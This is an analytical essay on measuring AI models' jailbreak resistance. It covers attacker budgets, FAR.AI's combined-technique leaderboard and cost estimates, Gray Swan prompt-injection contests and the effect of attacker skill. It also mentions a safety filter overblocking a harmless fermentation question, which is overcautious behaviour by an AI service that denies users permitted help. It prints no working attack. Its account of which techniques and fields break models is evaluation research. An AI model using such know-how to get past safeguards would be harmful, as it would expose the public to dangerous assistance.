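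The same comparison shows why testers might prefer the worst case to any single attack. One of the three attacks succeeded on 36% of goals with the original model and 67% with the safer version, while the other two succeeded more often on the original. An attacker free to choose would not use the first attack on the original, so its low success rate there offers little reassurance.

Computation is an imperfect measure of resistance because each try takes more of it on a larger model, even if that model is no harder to jailbreak. Under the attack that used the most computation, reaching half of the goals took 20 times as much on a model with 7 billion parameters as on a related one with 0.5 billion, but the larger model is also 14 times the size. Timm and colleagues estimate the attacker's cost in dollars instead.

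Nasr and colleagues want defences tested against attackers who spend considerable resources, but the defences they tested often took few queries to break. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before a success was 13 without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. Almost anyone who can send 13 queries can send 46. A score based on the number of queries needed would have ranked these defences, but none of them would have looked strong.

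Testers can measure the effort an attack takes and still assume a capable attacker, as they do with safes. Blaze (2004) explains in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* that no safe is impenetrable, so safes are rated by how long they should resist and against what tools. Testers work in a laboratory with the best equipment and techniques on the market. The highest ratings from Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, are for only 15, 30 and 60 minutes, much less time than a burglar would usually need. Even a government container rated at zero minutes can take an hour or more to open in the field.

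Ratings for combination locks also specify the attacker's skill. Testers consider the common Group 2 lock secure against non-experts, while a Group 1 lock should resist an expert for at least 20 hours. Blaze warns that such ratings are mainly for comparing locks, because somebody may invent better tools after the test. Some government teams now report results on AI models similarly, as the number of hours experts needed to find a jailbreak.

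### Choosing between the worst case and the average

Herley accepts the worst-case standard for settings that need very high assurance, but not for ordinary internet crime. There are two billion users and far too few criminals for each user to have a persistent attacker, and most people ignore most security advice without being regularly harmed. For a criminal to make money, the average attack must also earn more than it costs, counting failed attempts, finding victims and turning access into cash. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* illustrates how this differs from the worst-case standard.

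The 2011 paper gives the example of a security question about a pet. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally be able to get into that person's bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Only part of this applies to AI models. People who attack a model also have limited time and money, so making attacks slower or more expensive can deter them. But they do not divide their effort among two billion targets, because anyone with an account can attack the same model.

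Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to use an average when harm comes from many separate attempts. The developer draws a curve for each member of a red team, relating the time spent on evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. The combined curves give an estimate of how much time the safeguards add to a harmful project. The expected harm per year is then

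a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. Suppose that a project takes 30 days with an unprotected model and that safeguards add 60 days. If 20% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 2% for 90, the safeguards prevent 90% of the expected harm, even though everyone who persists succeeds. A yes-or-no verdict would give the safeguards no credit for this.

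The calculation doesn't require testers to find the strongest attacker. Clymer and colleagues ask for red-team members who are more competent on average than the novices they represent, so that the estimate is conservative. They acknowledge that the method is hard to justify when a few requests could cause serious harm, or when the harm would happen before the developer could respond.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is false if one person publishes a universal jailbreak that everyone else can use. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case separately. With their illustrative settings, the risk crossed the danger threshold three months after such a jailbreak appeared, so a developer who could respond within one month had enough time. A faster route to harm would leave less time.

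The worst case is the right measure when a single success could be catastrophic, when attackers can easily share a working method, or when a company claims that nobody can get past its safeguards. An average over realistic attackers is better for estimating total losses from something like fraud, if attackers each have to find their own method and many will give up.

The choice of attacker can decide which model looks safer. In the earlier invented example, 5% of novices and 60% of experts jailbreak model A, while 15% of novices and 40% of experts jailbreak model B. A company that expects mostly novices, each working alone, should prefer A. But if experts publish their methods and novices can use them equally well, the novices' rates rise towards 60% on A and 40% on B, and the company should prefer B.

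## The view that a standard attacker measures the model

If the choice of attackers can decide which model looks safer, one remedy is to use the same attackers on every model. With the goals, budget and judge fixed as well, the expected difference between two models' success rates is

R(A) − R(B) = Σ w(a) × v(g) × [s(a, g, A) − s(a, g, B)], summed over every attacker a and every goal g

Both models are scored with the same weights, so any difference in their success rates must come from the models. The rates don't have to match what real attackers would achieve, because only the comparison matters.

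However, other attackers might reverse the order, as some single methods did on small open-weight models. A standard attacker therefore measures the model well only if models keep much the same order under different attackers, which only experiments can show.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) made the practical case for a standard attacker. Companies had usually compared a new model's safeguards with those of their previous model. That shows whether the safeguards have improved, but not whether they are better than a competitor's. The difference matters to attackers, who can try another model when one refuses them.

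### How FAR.AI tested four models

Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through the companies' own services, with their safeguards in place. They used 360 goals, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are requests, with no stated motive, for technical information that has little legitimate use. The other half are less technical but openly harmful. Outside specialists reviewed the technical goals and agreed least about those on chemistry and explosives, where harmful and legitimate work overlap most.

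The standard attacker is a program that can combine 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, in more than 100 million ways. The program drew 1,000 combinations at random, without regard to how well the techniques work, and the red-teamer chose another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work. Both lists cover 23 basic strategies about evenly, and neither changes in response to the model's replies.

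Trying all 1,500 combinations on every goal and model would have taken more than two million attacks, so Timm and colleagues screened the combinations in three stages. In each field, a combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight goals, and then on at least half of 24 others. They tried the remaining combinations on all 72 goals in the field and counted those that succeeded on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks. The screening probably missed few universal jailbreaks, since a combination with a 75% chance of success on each goal would pass the first stage about 97% of the time.

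The judge counted a response as a jailbreak only if it passed three automated scores: how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. Timm and colleagues estimated the judge's error rates from 600 responses labelled by their own red team. The rates were similar for the two weaker companies' models. The judge missed 24.7% of the real jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5, and wrongly passed 4.6% and 3.0% of the failed attempts. It is therefore unlikely to have created the gap between Gemini and Grok. The sample also included 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none was a real jailbreak, so it can't be used to estimate how often the judge would miss one on those companies' models.

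The judge misses some successful jailbreaks, which makes the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If its errors were spread evenly, a combination that worked on every goal would score only about 76%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks, the same combination would score 67% and miss the threshold. The errors are probably not spread that evenly, because the red-teamer's list produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3. Even so, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of good safeguards than finding none in cybersecurity, where the judge missed only 11% of the real jailbreaks.

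Most models ran at a high reasoning setting throughout, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium setting in the first stage. The lower setting cannot explain why those two did best, because it should have made them easier to jailbreak.

### Random search against one expert

The table shows how many combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one field.

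| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random combinations | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) | 0 | 0 |
| 500 chosen by the red-teamer | 385 (77%) | 231 (46%) | 0 | 0 |

The red-teamer's hit rate was 12 times that of random search on Grok and 26 times on Gemini. Grok's hit rate was only 3.5 times Gemini's under random search and 1.7 times under the red-teamer's choices, so for these two models, the attacker affected the hit rate far more than the model did. This was not true of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, on which the red-teamer did no better than random search.

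Expertise helped about equally on both models when success is measured in odds, the number of successes for each failure. The red-teamer raised the odds from 0.067 to 3.35 on Grok, about 50 times, and from 0.018 to 0.86 on Gemini, about 47 times. The gap between the models hardly changed, since Grok's odds were 3.7 times Gemini's under random search and 3.9 times under the red-teamer's choices. The earlier ratios, which compare percentages, seem to show that expertise helped twice as much on Gemini as on Grok and halved the gap between them. Most of that comes from the 100% ceiling on percentages, which odds don't have. Grok started at 6.3%, so its rate could not have risen 26 times without passing 100%.

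Someone who knew both of Grok's results but only Gemini's random result could therefore have predicted the red-teamer's rate on Gemini. Multiplying Gemini's odds by 50 gives a rate of 48%, close to the actual 46%. Multiplying its percentage by 12 would have given 22%, and adding the 71 points Grok gained would have given 73%. We would expect this pattern if one number described each attacker's strength and another described each model's resistance.

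This is the best evidence from the leaderboard that a standard attacker can measure a model, but it is only one successful prediction, and it depends on just 18 hits from random search on Gemini. Allowing for chance, the ratio between the two models' odds under random search could be from about 2 to 6.

The two lists also exposed similar weak spots, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the red-teamer exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and did not uncover new ones. Some of the agreement may come from biology alone, where random search found no universal jailbreaks on either model. Individual techniques were less consistent. Some raised success rates across models and fields, while others helped only in some. A list that relied heavily on the less consistent techniques might rank the models differently, which is a reason for a standard attacker to use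 many techniques.

Expertise here means knowing which techniques to combine. Random search used several that made no difference or lowered the success rate, and the red-teamer left these out. Even a novice would usually copy a jailbreak that had worked for someone else, so the 12-fold and 26-fold increases probably overstate the difference between experts and ordinary attackers.

All 500 choices also came from one person. They measure that person's list quite precisely but provide little evidence of how much experts differ. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks because these cost more to run, although they expect such attacks to be particularly effective on the best-defended models.

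### What the companies had defended

If the leaderboard measures the models, its results should reflect differences in their safeguards. Timm and colleagues' data can test this, because they also sent each model all 360 requests without a jailbreak, ten times each, and recorded how often the company's service blocked a request before the model wrote anything.

Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests and almost none in the other fields. Grok's service blocked more than 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and few elsewhere. Random search found universal jailbreaks on both models in every field except biology, so the results reflect where these two companies had put their strongest filters. Grok's partial blocking in chemistry did not prevent a universal jailbreak there.

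Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, offers an explanation in an interview summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. He says that companies all started with biology, that their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year of work before they are ready. Dangerous questions are also easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry, he says, because much of the sensitive knowledge in chemistry has industrial uses.

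The same test can compare successive models from one company. The red-teamer found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four fields stayed about the same or rose. A single overall score would have hidden the improvement in biology, because random search found more universal jailbreaks in total on the newer model.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero, but their safeguards worked differently. Anthropic's service blocked every request in all five fields before Fable 5 could answer. OpenAI's service blocked most requests in biology and cybersecurity but no more than 20% in the other fields, where GPT-5.6 Sol itself nearly always refused or avoided giving harmful details. An attacker who found a way around the filters might therefore get very different results from the two models.

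In ten tries without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 180 technical requests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so for one request, and Fable 5 for none. None of the four models answered any of the 180 openly harmful requests. Gemini was almost as well protected as the two best models against someone who only repeated a question, but far worse protected against someone who combined known techniques. Testing with a standard attacker that only repeated requests would not have revealed this weakness.

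### The price of a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues also estimate how much an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. Their main formula can be written as

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × D

The first factor, c, is the average price of one try, based on the length of the texts and the company's charges.

The bracket is the average number of tries spent on each combination. The attacker first tests a combination on eight goals and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than four. A share s of combinations pass this quick test and go on to a full test of 103 tries, including the first eight. If one combination in ten passes, the average is 17.5 tries. The full test uses 103 tries because that is the smallest number that keeps the chance of wrongly accepting a method with a true success rate of 75% to at most 5%, while giving a method with a true rate of 85% at least an 80%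 chance of being accepted.

If the list has N combinations and we expect W of them to pass both tests, the attacker expects to go through N ÷ W combinations. For example, if 20 in 1,000 would pass, the attacker goes through about 50. Before calculating W, Timm and colleagues discount combinations with middling success rates and give no credit to any that worked on half of the goals or fewer.

D corrects for near-duplicates. Timm and colleagues compare each pair of combinations by the share of techniques they have in common. If ten equally good combinations succeed, D is 1 when they have no techniques in common, 2.8 when each pair has a 20% overlap, and 10 when all ten are identical. The idea is that a model with ten separate weaknesses is more exposed than one with a single weakness that shows up ten times.

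This correction is questionable for the attacker the formula describes, who works through the list in random order and stops at the first success. That attacker would find one of ten successes equally quickly whether or not the ten resembled each other. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different list, to whom ten versions of one idea are worth little more than one. The correction also narrows the differences between models. With a list of 1,000 and a 20% overlap, ten successes give an estimate of 280 combinations and 60 successes give 213, so six times as many successes reduce the estimated search by only a quarter.

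The table gives the estimates for the two weaker models. The "quick test" columns are for the attacker just described, and the "full test" columns are for one who spends 103 tries on every combination.

| Field | Grok 4.5: quick test | Grok 4.5: full test | Gemini 3.1 Pro: quick test | Gemini 3.1 Pro: full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
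| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also gives a third, much lower cost of $24 for cyberattacks on Grok. This is the average cost per universal jailbreak found in a long random search in that field, with near-duplicates counted as separate finds. The $206 figure is for an attacker who wants one jailbreak, pays to confirm that it is reliable and gets little credit for near-duplicates. The $954 figure is for an attacker who also wastes full tests on combinations that a quick test would have ruled out. The highest figure is 40 times the lowest, although all three describe the same model and come from the same experiment.

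The choice of estimate changes which field looks weakest. Cyberattacks were the easiest field to jailbreak on Grok by the simple average, but by the other two estimates they were the hardest of the four fields in which random search succeeded. This may be because many of the successful cyber combinations resembled each other or only just passed the threshold.

FAR.AI's best-known figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are simple averages over all five fields. They imply that the random search cost about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The $58 figure includes any combination that was universal in at least one field, and none was universal in biology on Grok 4.5, so FAR.AI's announcement is wrong to describe the attack as working in every field.

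Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under all of these assumptions, but the size of the gap varied. In cybersecurity, Gemini cost 2.8 times as much as Grok for the attacker with the quick test and 6.5 times as much for the one without it. Timm and colleagues also varied the length of the quick test, the threshold for a universal jailbreak and the strictness of the full test, and the order of the models never changed. So the dollar figures are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and leave out the cost of building them.

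The figures are also for random search. Going by the hit rates, an attacker drawing combinations at random would need about 16 on average to find a universal jailbreak on Grok and 56 on Gemini. An attacker with the red-teamer's list would need between one and two on Grok and about two on Gemini. Gemini holds up considerably better than Grok against random search, but the difference hardly matters when the attacker has the list.

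### When a standard attacker never succeeds

When random search found no universal jailbreak, W was practically zero and the formula gave no usable answer. Timm and colleagues then set W to 3, because a search expected to produce three successes has only about a 5% chance of producing none. This gives the figure of "over $14,200", which means that if a universal jailbreak exists among such combinations, an attacker searching the same way would probably have to spend at least that much to find it, and perhaps far more.

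The $14,200 figure also appears for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it reflects the size of the search, not how well each model would resist a longer one. Spending that much might not be enough to break Fable 5, and other kinds of attackers might need to spend less. Gleave thinks a determined expert could break Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within weeks, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

The zeros still put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly ahead of the other two. When 1,000 random combinations produce no hits, the true hit rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3%, and Gemini's was 1.8%. But the zeros don't establish whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger, because one could have a true rate of 0.2% and the other a rate a thousand times lower.

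A more skilled attacker makes the test more sensitive. Finding nothing among 500 combinations like the red-teamer's makes a hit rate above 0.6% unlikely. Expertise is known to raise the odds 50-fold only on Grok and Gemini, but if it did the same on these models, a 0.6% rate for the red-teamer would correspond to about one success in 8,000 random combinations, which a random search of 1,000 would usually miss. The zeros from the red-teamer's list would therefore be stronger evidence that the models resist jailbreaks than the zeros from the random list.

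Very weak models present the opposite problem. In another FAR.AI evaluation, *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill broke the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every field. A stronger attacker could hardly do better, so this test could not distinguish DeepSeek-V4-Pro from a model even easier to break. A standard attacker separates models well only if it succeeds sometimes but not always.

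Even when every model can be jailbroken, the time it takes can distinguish them. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for every leading model they tried, but the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Davies adds that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. If the testers became more skilled over those six months, the increase in time understates how much the safeguards improved.

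### Other standard attackers

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced another fixed set of attacks, which a working group from universities and industry had developed. The testers first measure how safely a model responds to ordinary harmful requests, and then how safely it responds when the requests come with jailbreaks. The difference is the Resilience Gap:

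Resilience Gap = safety score without jailbreaks − safety score with jailbreaks

The same automated judge scores both halves. In the first version, 0.5, the average score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of the 39 received a lower safety grade. The average for five models that also accept images fell by 25.27 points. MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026, with a more accurate judge and more types of attack.

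Measuring how far a model's safety score falls under attack separates the effect of the jailbreaks from the model's ordinary failures to refuse. This is useful to a developer, but the gap alone is a poor guide to which model is safer. Suppose one model's score falls from 95% to 75% and another's from 60% to 50%. The second model has half the gap but gives twice as many unsafe responses under attack.

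MLCommons found that a tactic's effectiveness varied widely from one model to another. The average gap therefore depends on how often the test uses each tactic, and another reasonable mix could rank the models differently. The close agreement between FAR.AI's two lists may not hold for other sets of attacks, especially since both lists used the same techniques.

Any fixed set of attacks also becomes an easier test as companies learn to block it. FAR.AI wants them to, and its leaderboard comes with a minimum standard for defending against these known techniques. But a company could meet the standard by blocking the 67 techniques while remaining vulnerable to others, and its score would then improve more than its security. FAR.AI plans to update the attacks for this reason, which will make new scores hard to compare with old ones unless it also retests some of the same models.

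A company can also do well on FAR.AI's test by blocking too much. Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated it as a biology question and switched him to another model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index of 56 models that penalizes this kind of overblocking. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. One of the index's five tests uses a standard set of common jailbreak techniques, and Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated ones.

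Artificial Analysis runs the same attacks on closed and open-weight models. It tests closed models through their makers' own services, but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters, since an attacker could do the same. Testing each model with the safeguards an attacker would face is a sensible way to compare risk, but a closed model may rank as safer because of its filters rather than because it is better at refusing.

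Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* can rank even the best-defended models because it reports the chance that a single attempt will succeed. One successful attempt is much easier to achieve than a method that works on 75% of goals. The attacks include multi-turn conversations, and the company collects attacks through public contests, so this standard attacker benefits from the skill of many people. The results cover 54 models, including some newer than those FAR.AI tested in July.

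| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's models again did better than Google's, and the three models ranked in the same order in both fields. But all three were slightly weaker in biology than in chemistry, whereas in FAR.AI's random search biology was the best-defended field on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The two tests used different models, goals, attacks and definitions of success, and any of these differences could explain the reversal.

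## How much human skill changes the rate

Unlike a fixed list of attacks, human attackers vary in skill. Timm and colleagues found that expert guidance raised the average success rate on every model, but comparing expert choices with random search does not show how much one person differs from another. Measuring that requires many people attacking the same systems.

### Novices and self-described experts

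For *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT before, through social media and word of mouth. Nearly two thirds were between 18 and 25. Before starting, each person rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers called those who answered 1 to 5 novices and the rest experts, with 46 people in each group. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their jailbreaks, and the other half had to work without AI.

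Everyone had the same goal, which was to get GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write a believable fake news story. They could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they liked, and each received a $15 gift card. The researchers scored the responses by hand, giving 0 for a refusal and more for a more detailed answer. If s(i, j) is the score for person i's try number j, each person's two results were

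maximum gain = the largest s(i, j) over all tries

accumulated success = the sum of s(i, j) over all tries

Experts more often reached a maximum gain of 2 or 3, while some novices finished with 0. Experts also generally had higher accumulated success. Yu and colleagues show this gap in charts but do not test whether it could be due to chance. They stress in their summary that people often succeeded regardless of expertise. Both findings can hold, because a novice who failed many times needed only one detailed answer to reach a high maximum gain.

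Both scores reflect persistence as well as skill, especially accumulated success. Someone who averages 0.5 over 20 tries accumulates 10 points, twice as many as someone who averages 1 over five tries. Since people chose when to stop, some of the experts' lead may have come from trying longer.

Some of the difference between experts and novices also came from knowing other people's methods. Forty-one of the experts copied jailbreaks already circulating online. Most of the novices (39 of 46) tried the plain request, which never worked, but only 11 experts did. The novices who invented their own methods produced a wider variety than the experts, and one new approach worked at least once for everyone who tried it.

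The label "expert" is also generous, because few participants rated themselves 8 or higher. Professional red-teamers might have done much better than these experts, although the target was easy enough that maximum gain might not have reflected the difference.

Maximum gain did not differ significantly between people who could use ChatGPT and those who could not. But the reported test statistic implies a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, and with 46 people in each group, the true effect could be from zero to about 0.7. The study is too small to show that AI assistance made no difference, and the assistants available now are far more capable.

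### Differences among paid crowd workers

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid a much larger group, 324 American crowd workers, to attack 12 early Anthropic models, in three sizes and with four levels of protection. The workers chose their own topics and held 38,961 conversations. After each one, they rated their success from 0 to 4, and a program separately scored how harmful the model's worst reply was.

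About 50 of the workers produced 80% of the attacks. To separate how effective a worker was from how much that worker did, Ganguli and colleagues fitted a statistical model that can be written, slightly simplified, as

score = model effect + worker effect + intent effect + platform effect + chance

The worker effect is how much better or worse a worker's attacks did than an average worker's would have done on the same models. Making more attacks makes the estimate more precise but does not raise it. The intent effect adjusts for some workers trying to get more harmful replies than others, and the platform effect adjusts for differences between the two websites where the researchers recruited workers.

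Some workers were clearly more effective than average and others clearly less, but the main differences between models remained after accounting for this. One reason is that Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had, so the best workers could not all choose the same one.

This is good evidence that unequal skill did not distort the averages, but it does not show whether skilled and unskilled workers would rank the models in the same order. The statistical model gives each worker a single effect, which assumes the same advantage on every model, so an attacker-by-model interaction would not have shown up. Other researchers could look for one, since Ganguli and colleagues published the attacks with an anonymous number for each worker.

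The workers' ratings of their own success are a poor guide to skill. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with each other and the original worker was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A worker who looks skilled by their own ratings may just rate generously. The published estimates of each worker's effectiveness avoid this problem by using the program's harm scores.

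Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a type of successful attack that appears nowhere in the crowd workers' conversations, despite the large number of workers.

### Success in large contests

Public contests involve many more attempts than either study. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as sending emails or making purchases. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded.

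Only part of this contest tested jailbreaks. In some scenarios people attacked the agent directly, as its user, and in others they used prompt injection. Zou and colleagues give success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for prompt injection. Both rates are above the overall 3.4%, so they must exclude many of the attempts. Many of the direct attacks aimed to break a company's rules, for example by getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records, and did not involve weapons or other dangerous knowledge.

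On average, each participant made about 900 attempts and had 31 successes. Gray Swan later interviewed a participant with 924 different successes, who had tied for first place and came fourth on speed. Since 924 is 21 times 44, the leaders had probably beaten all 44 scenarios on 21 of the 22 models (one joined late). If so, at least four people had a per-goal success rate of practically 100%, compared with at most about 3% for the average participant.

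Those four would account for at least 6% of all successes, although they were only 0.2% of the participants. Their share would be higher on the best-defended models, which fewer other people can break. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* lists 1,636 successes against the top-ranked model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 3,491 against the tenth. If each of the four beat all 44 scenarios on both models, they supplied at least 11% of the successes on the first and 5% on the second.

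Dziemian and colleagues published more about individual participants in Gray Swan's later contest, which tested only prompt injection. The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. The table gives per-person figures, assuming that the same 50 people led in both.

| | Top 50 | Other 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person | about 4,780 | about 79 |
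| Successes per person | about 152 | about 2.5 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 3.2% | 3.2% |

Dziemian and colleagues infer that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The influence is clear, but these figures are weak evidence of skill. The top 50 had 60 times as many successes per person because they made 60 times as many attempts.

The evidence of skill is better in the search for reusable methods. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and four of these each came from a single person. One person's method worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. Successful attacks on two of the models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply around the time such methods appeared. One participant's idea can therefore raise the attack success rate against a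 model for the whole contest.

### Skill, effort and choice of target

Someone with many successes may be skilled, but may also have tried longer, chosen easier goals or known about earlier leaks. Effort is the easiest of these to correct for, by dividing successes by attempts. This correction is necessary for most public data, since attempts were just as unevenly spread among the users of Dreadnode's site.

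The share of attempts that succeed still depends on which targets a person chose. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could switch between models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose that one person succeeds 10 times in 1,000 attempts on Opus, and another succeeds 60 times in 1,000 attempts on Gemini. The second has a success rate six times as high. But an average participant would have had 5 successes on Opus and 85 on Gemini, so the first person did twice as well as average and the second did worse. A fairer measure is

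relative skill = actual successes ÷ successes expected from an average participant making the same attempts

which gives 2.0 for the first person and 0.7 for the second. The expected number should also allow for the scenarios each person chose. The top 50 in the contest may have had more skill than their 3.2% suggests if they spent more of their attempts on hard targets. Contest organisers have the records to check this.

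Comparing people who had different goals is even less informative. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people spent up to 45 minutes each trying to get a model to produce stereotypes. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts (63%), 20 times the rate in Gray Swan's contest. But their goal was much easier than the contestants', and each attempt was a conversation, averaging almost seven turns, so the higher rate doesn't show that they were better attackers.

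These 20 people may still have had useful knowledge, since they came from groups targeted by stereotypes. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts the participants in earlier studies into expert red-teamers, subject experts, crowd workers and the general public. A chemist can tell whether an answer about a toxic substance is correct but may not know how to get it from a model, while a red-teamer may get the answer but be unable to check it. Some of Ganguli and colleagues' crowd workers asked about bombs and drugs but could not necessarily judge the replies.

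Knowledge of earlier leaks is harder to separate from skill, because it is arguably part of it. If testers want to predict what experts could do to a model tomorrow, it makes sense to let the experts use everything they know. But a novice can get a known method in minutes, and the method may stop working once the company blocks it. The ability to invent new methods lasts longer, and testers could measure it more directly by giving every participant the same known methods at the start.

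### Labels that depend on the result

The simplest way to identify experts is by their success, but the label then cannot explain why they succeeded. Suppose that 1,000 equally skilled people each make ten tries, with a 20% chance of success on each. The most successful 100 will average about 44%, and the least successful 100 will average zero. Someone who calls the first group experts and the second novices will find a 44-point gap that is due entirely to luck. If both groups try again, both will average about 20%.

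In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed a ten-day contest run by two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box, in which players tried to extract protected data from AI applications or make them give wrong verdicts. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks, and the researchers counted only those 217 as active. The median active player solved ten tasks, but the median registered person solved none. The easiest task had a success rate of 42% among everyone who registered and 98% among active players. A high rate among active players is expected, because people had to solve a task to be counted as active. The rate among people who tried the easiest task must be somewhere in between.

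Bozdemir and colleagues also divided the active players into two experience tiers by the number of tasks they had solved. Of the 124 players who had solved at least ten, 73 solved the final and hardest task, compared with only one of the 93 players in the lower tier. This comparison is partly circular, because the final task counted toward the ten.

Leaving the final task out of the label removes the circularity, and the published counts are detailed enough to do this. Of the 123 players who solved the other ten tasks, 72 (59%) also solved the final one, compared with two (2%) of the remaining 94 active players. Success on ten tasks therefore strongly predicted success on an eleventh. The gap may still reflect time as well as skill, since about half of the players in the lower tier never started the final task.

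Prizes are no better as a label for skill. Gray Swan gave cash prizes to 161 people in its 2025 agent contest, but its rules reserved 50 of the prizes for newcomers who had just achieved their first success.

A label assigned before the attack avoids circularity. The team behind *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of Anthropic's safeguards, asked people who applied to its red-teaming programme whether they were new to jailbreaking, hobbyists or full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting security flaws. Yu and colleagues' ratings also came before the task. However, people can misjudge their own skill. If a share e of each labelled group really belongs in the other, then

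measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If 20% of the people in each skill group belong in the other, a true gap of 50 percentage points appears as 30. Self-ratings can also exaggerate the effect of skill, because people who call themselves experts may be more motivated and try longer.

Job titles can also be a poor guide to an attacker's skill. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that a student from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

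In 2024, Yu and colleagues called for more objective measures of expertise, but the large contests since then have mostly continued to describe people by their results. A better method would be to give everyone the same goals and time on a practice model, group them by score, and then randomly assign people from each group to the models under test. The practice scores would still depend partly on luck, but that luck would not carry over to the test results.

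### How a few people move an average

Suppose 100 people each attempt the same 100 goals on two models. Most are ordinary attackers, who reach 2% of the goals on model A and 3% on model B. A few are very able and reach 80% on A and 20% on B. The table shows how the average success rate depends on how many of the 100 are very able.

| Very able people | Model A: average | Model B: average |
|---|---|---|
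| 1 | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 4.7% |

The median is 2% for A and 3% for B in every row, so B is always the weaker model by that measure. By the average, B is weaker when the group includes one very able person, but A is weaker when it includes two, so replacing one recruit can reverse the order.

When five people are very able, they produce 68% of all the successes on A. If each of them also makes ten times as many attempts as anyone else, and their chances of success per attempt stay the same, the share of all attempts on A that succeed rises from 5.9% to 29%. Real contests have both features, since the people who succeed most also tend to try most.

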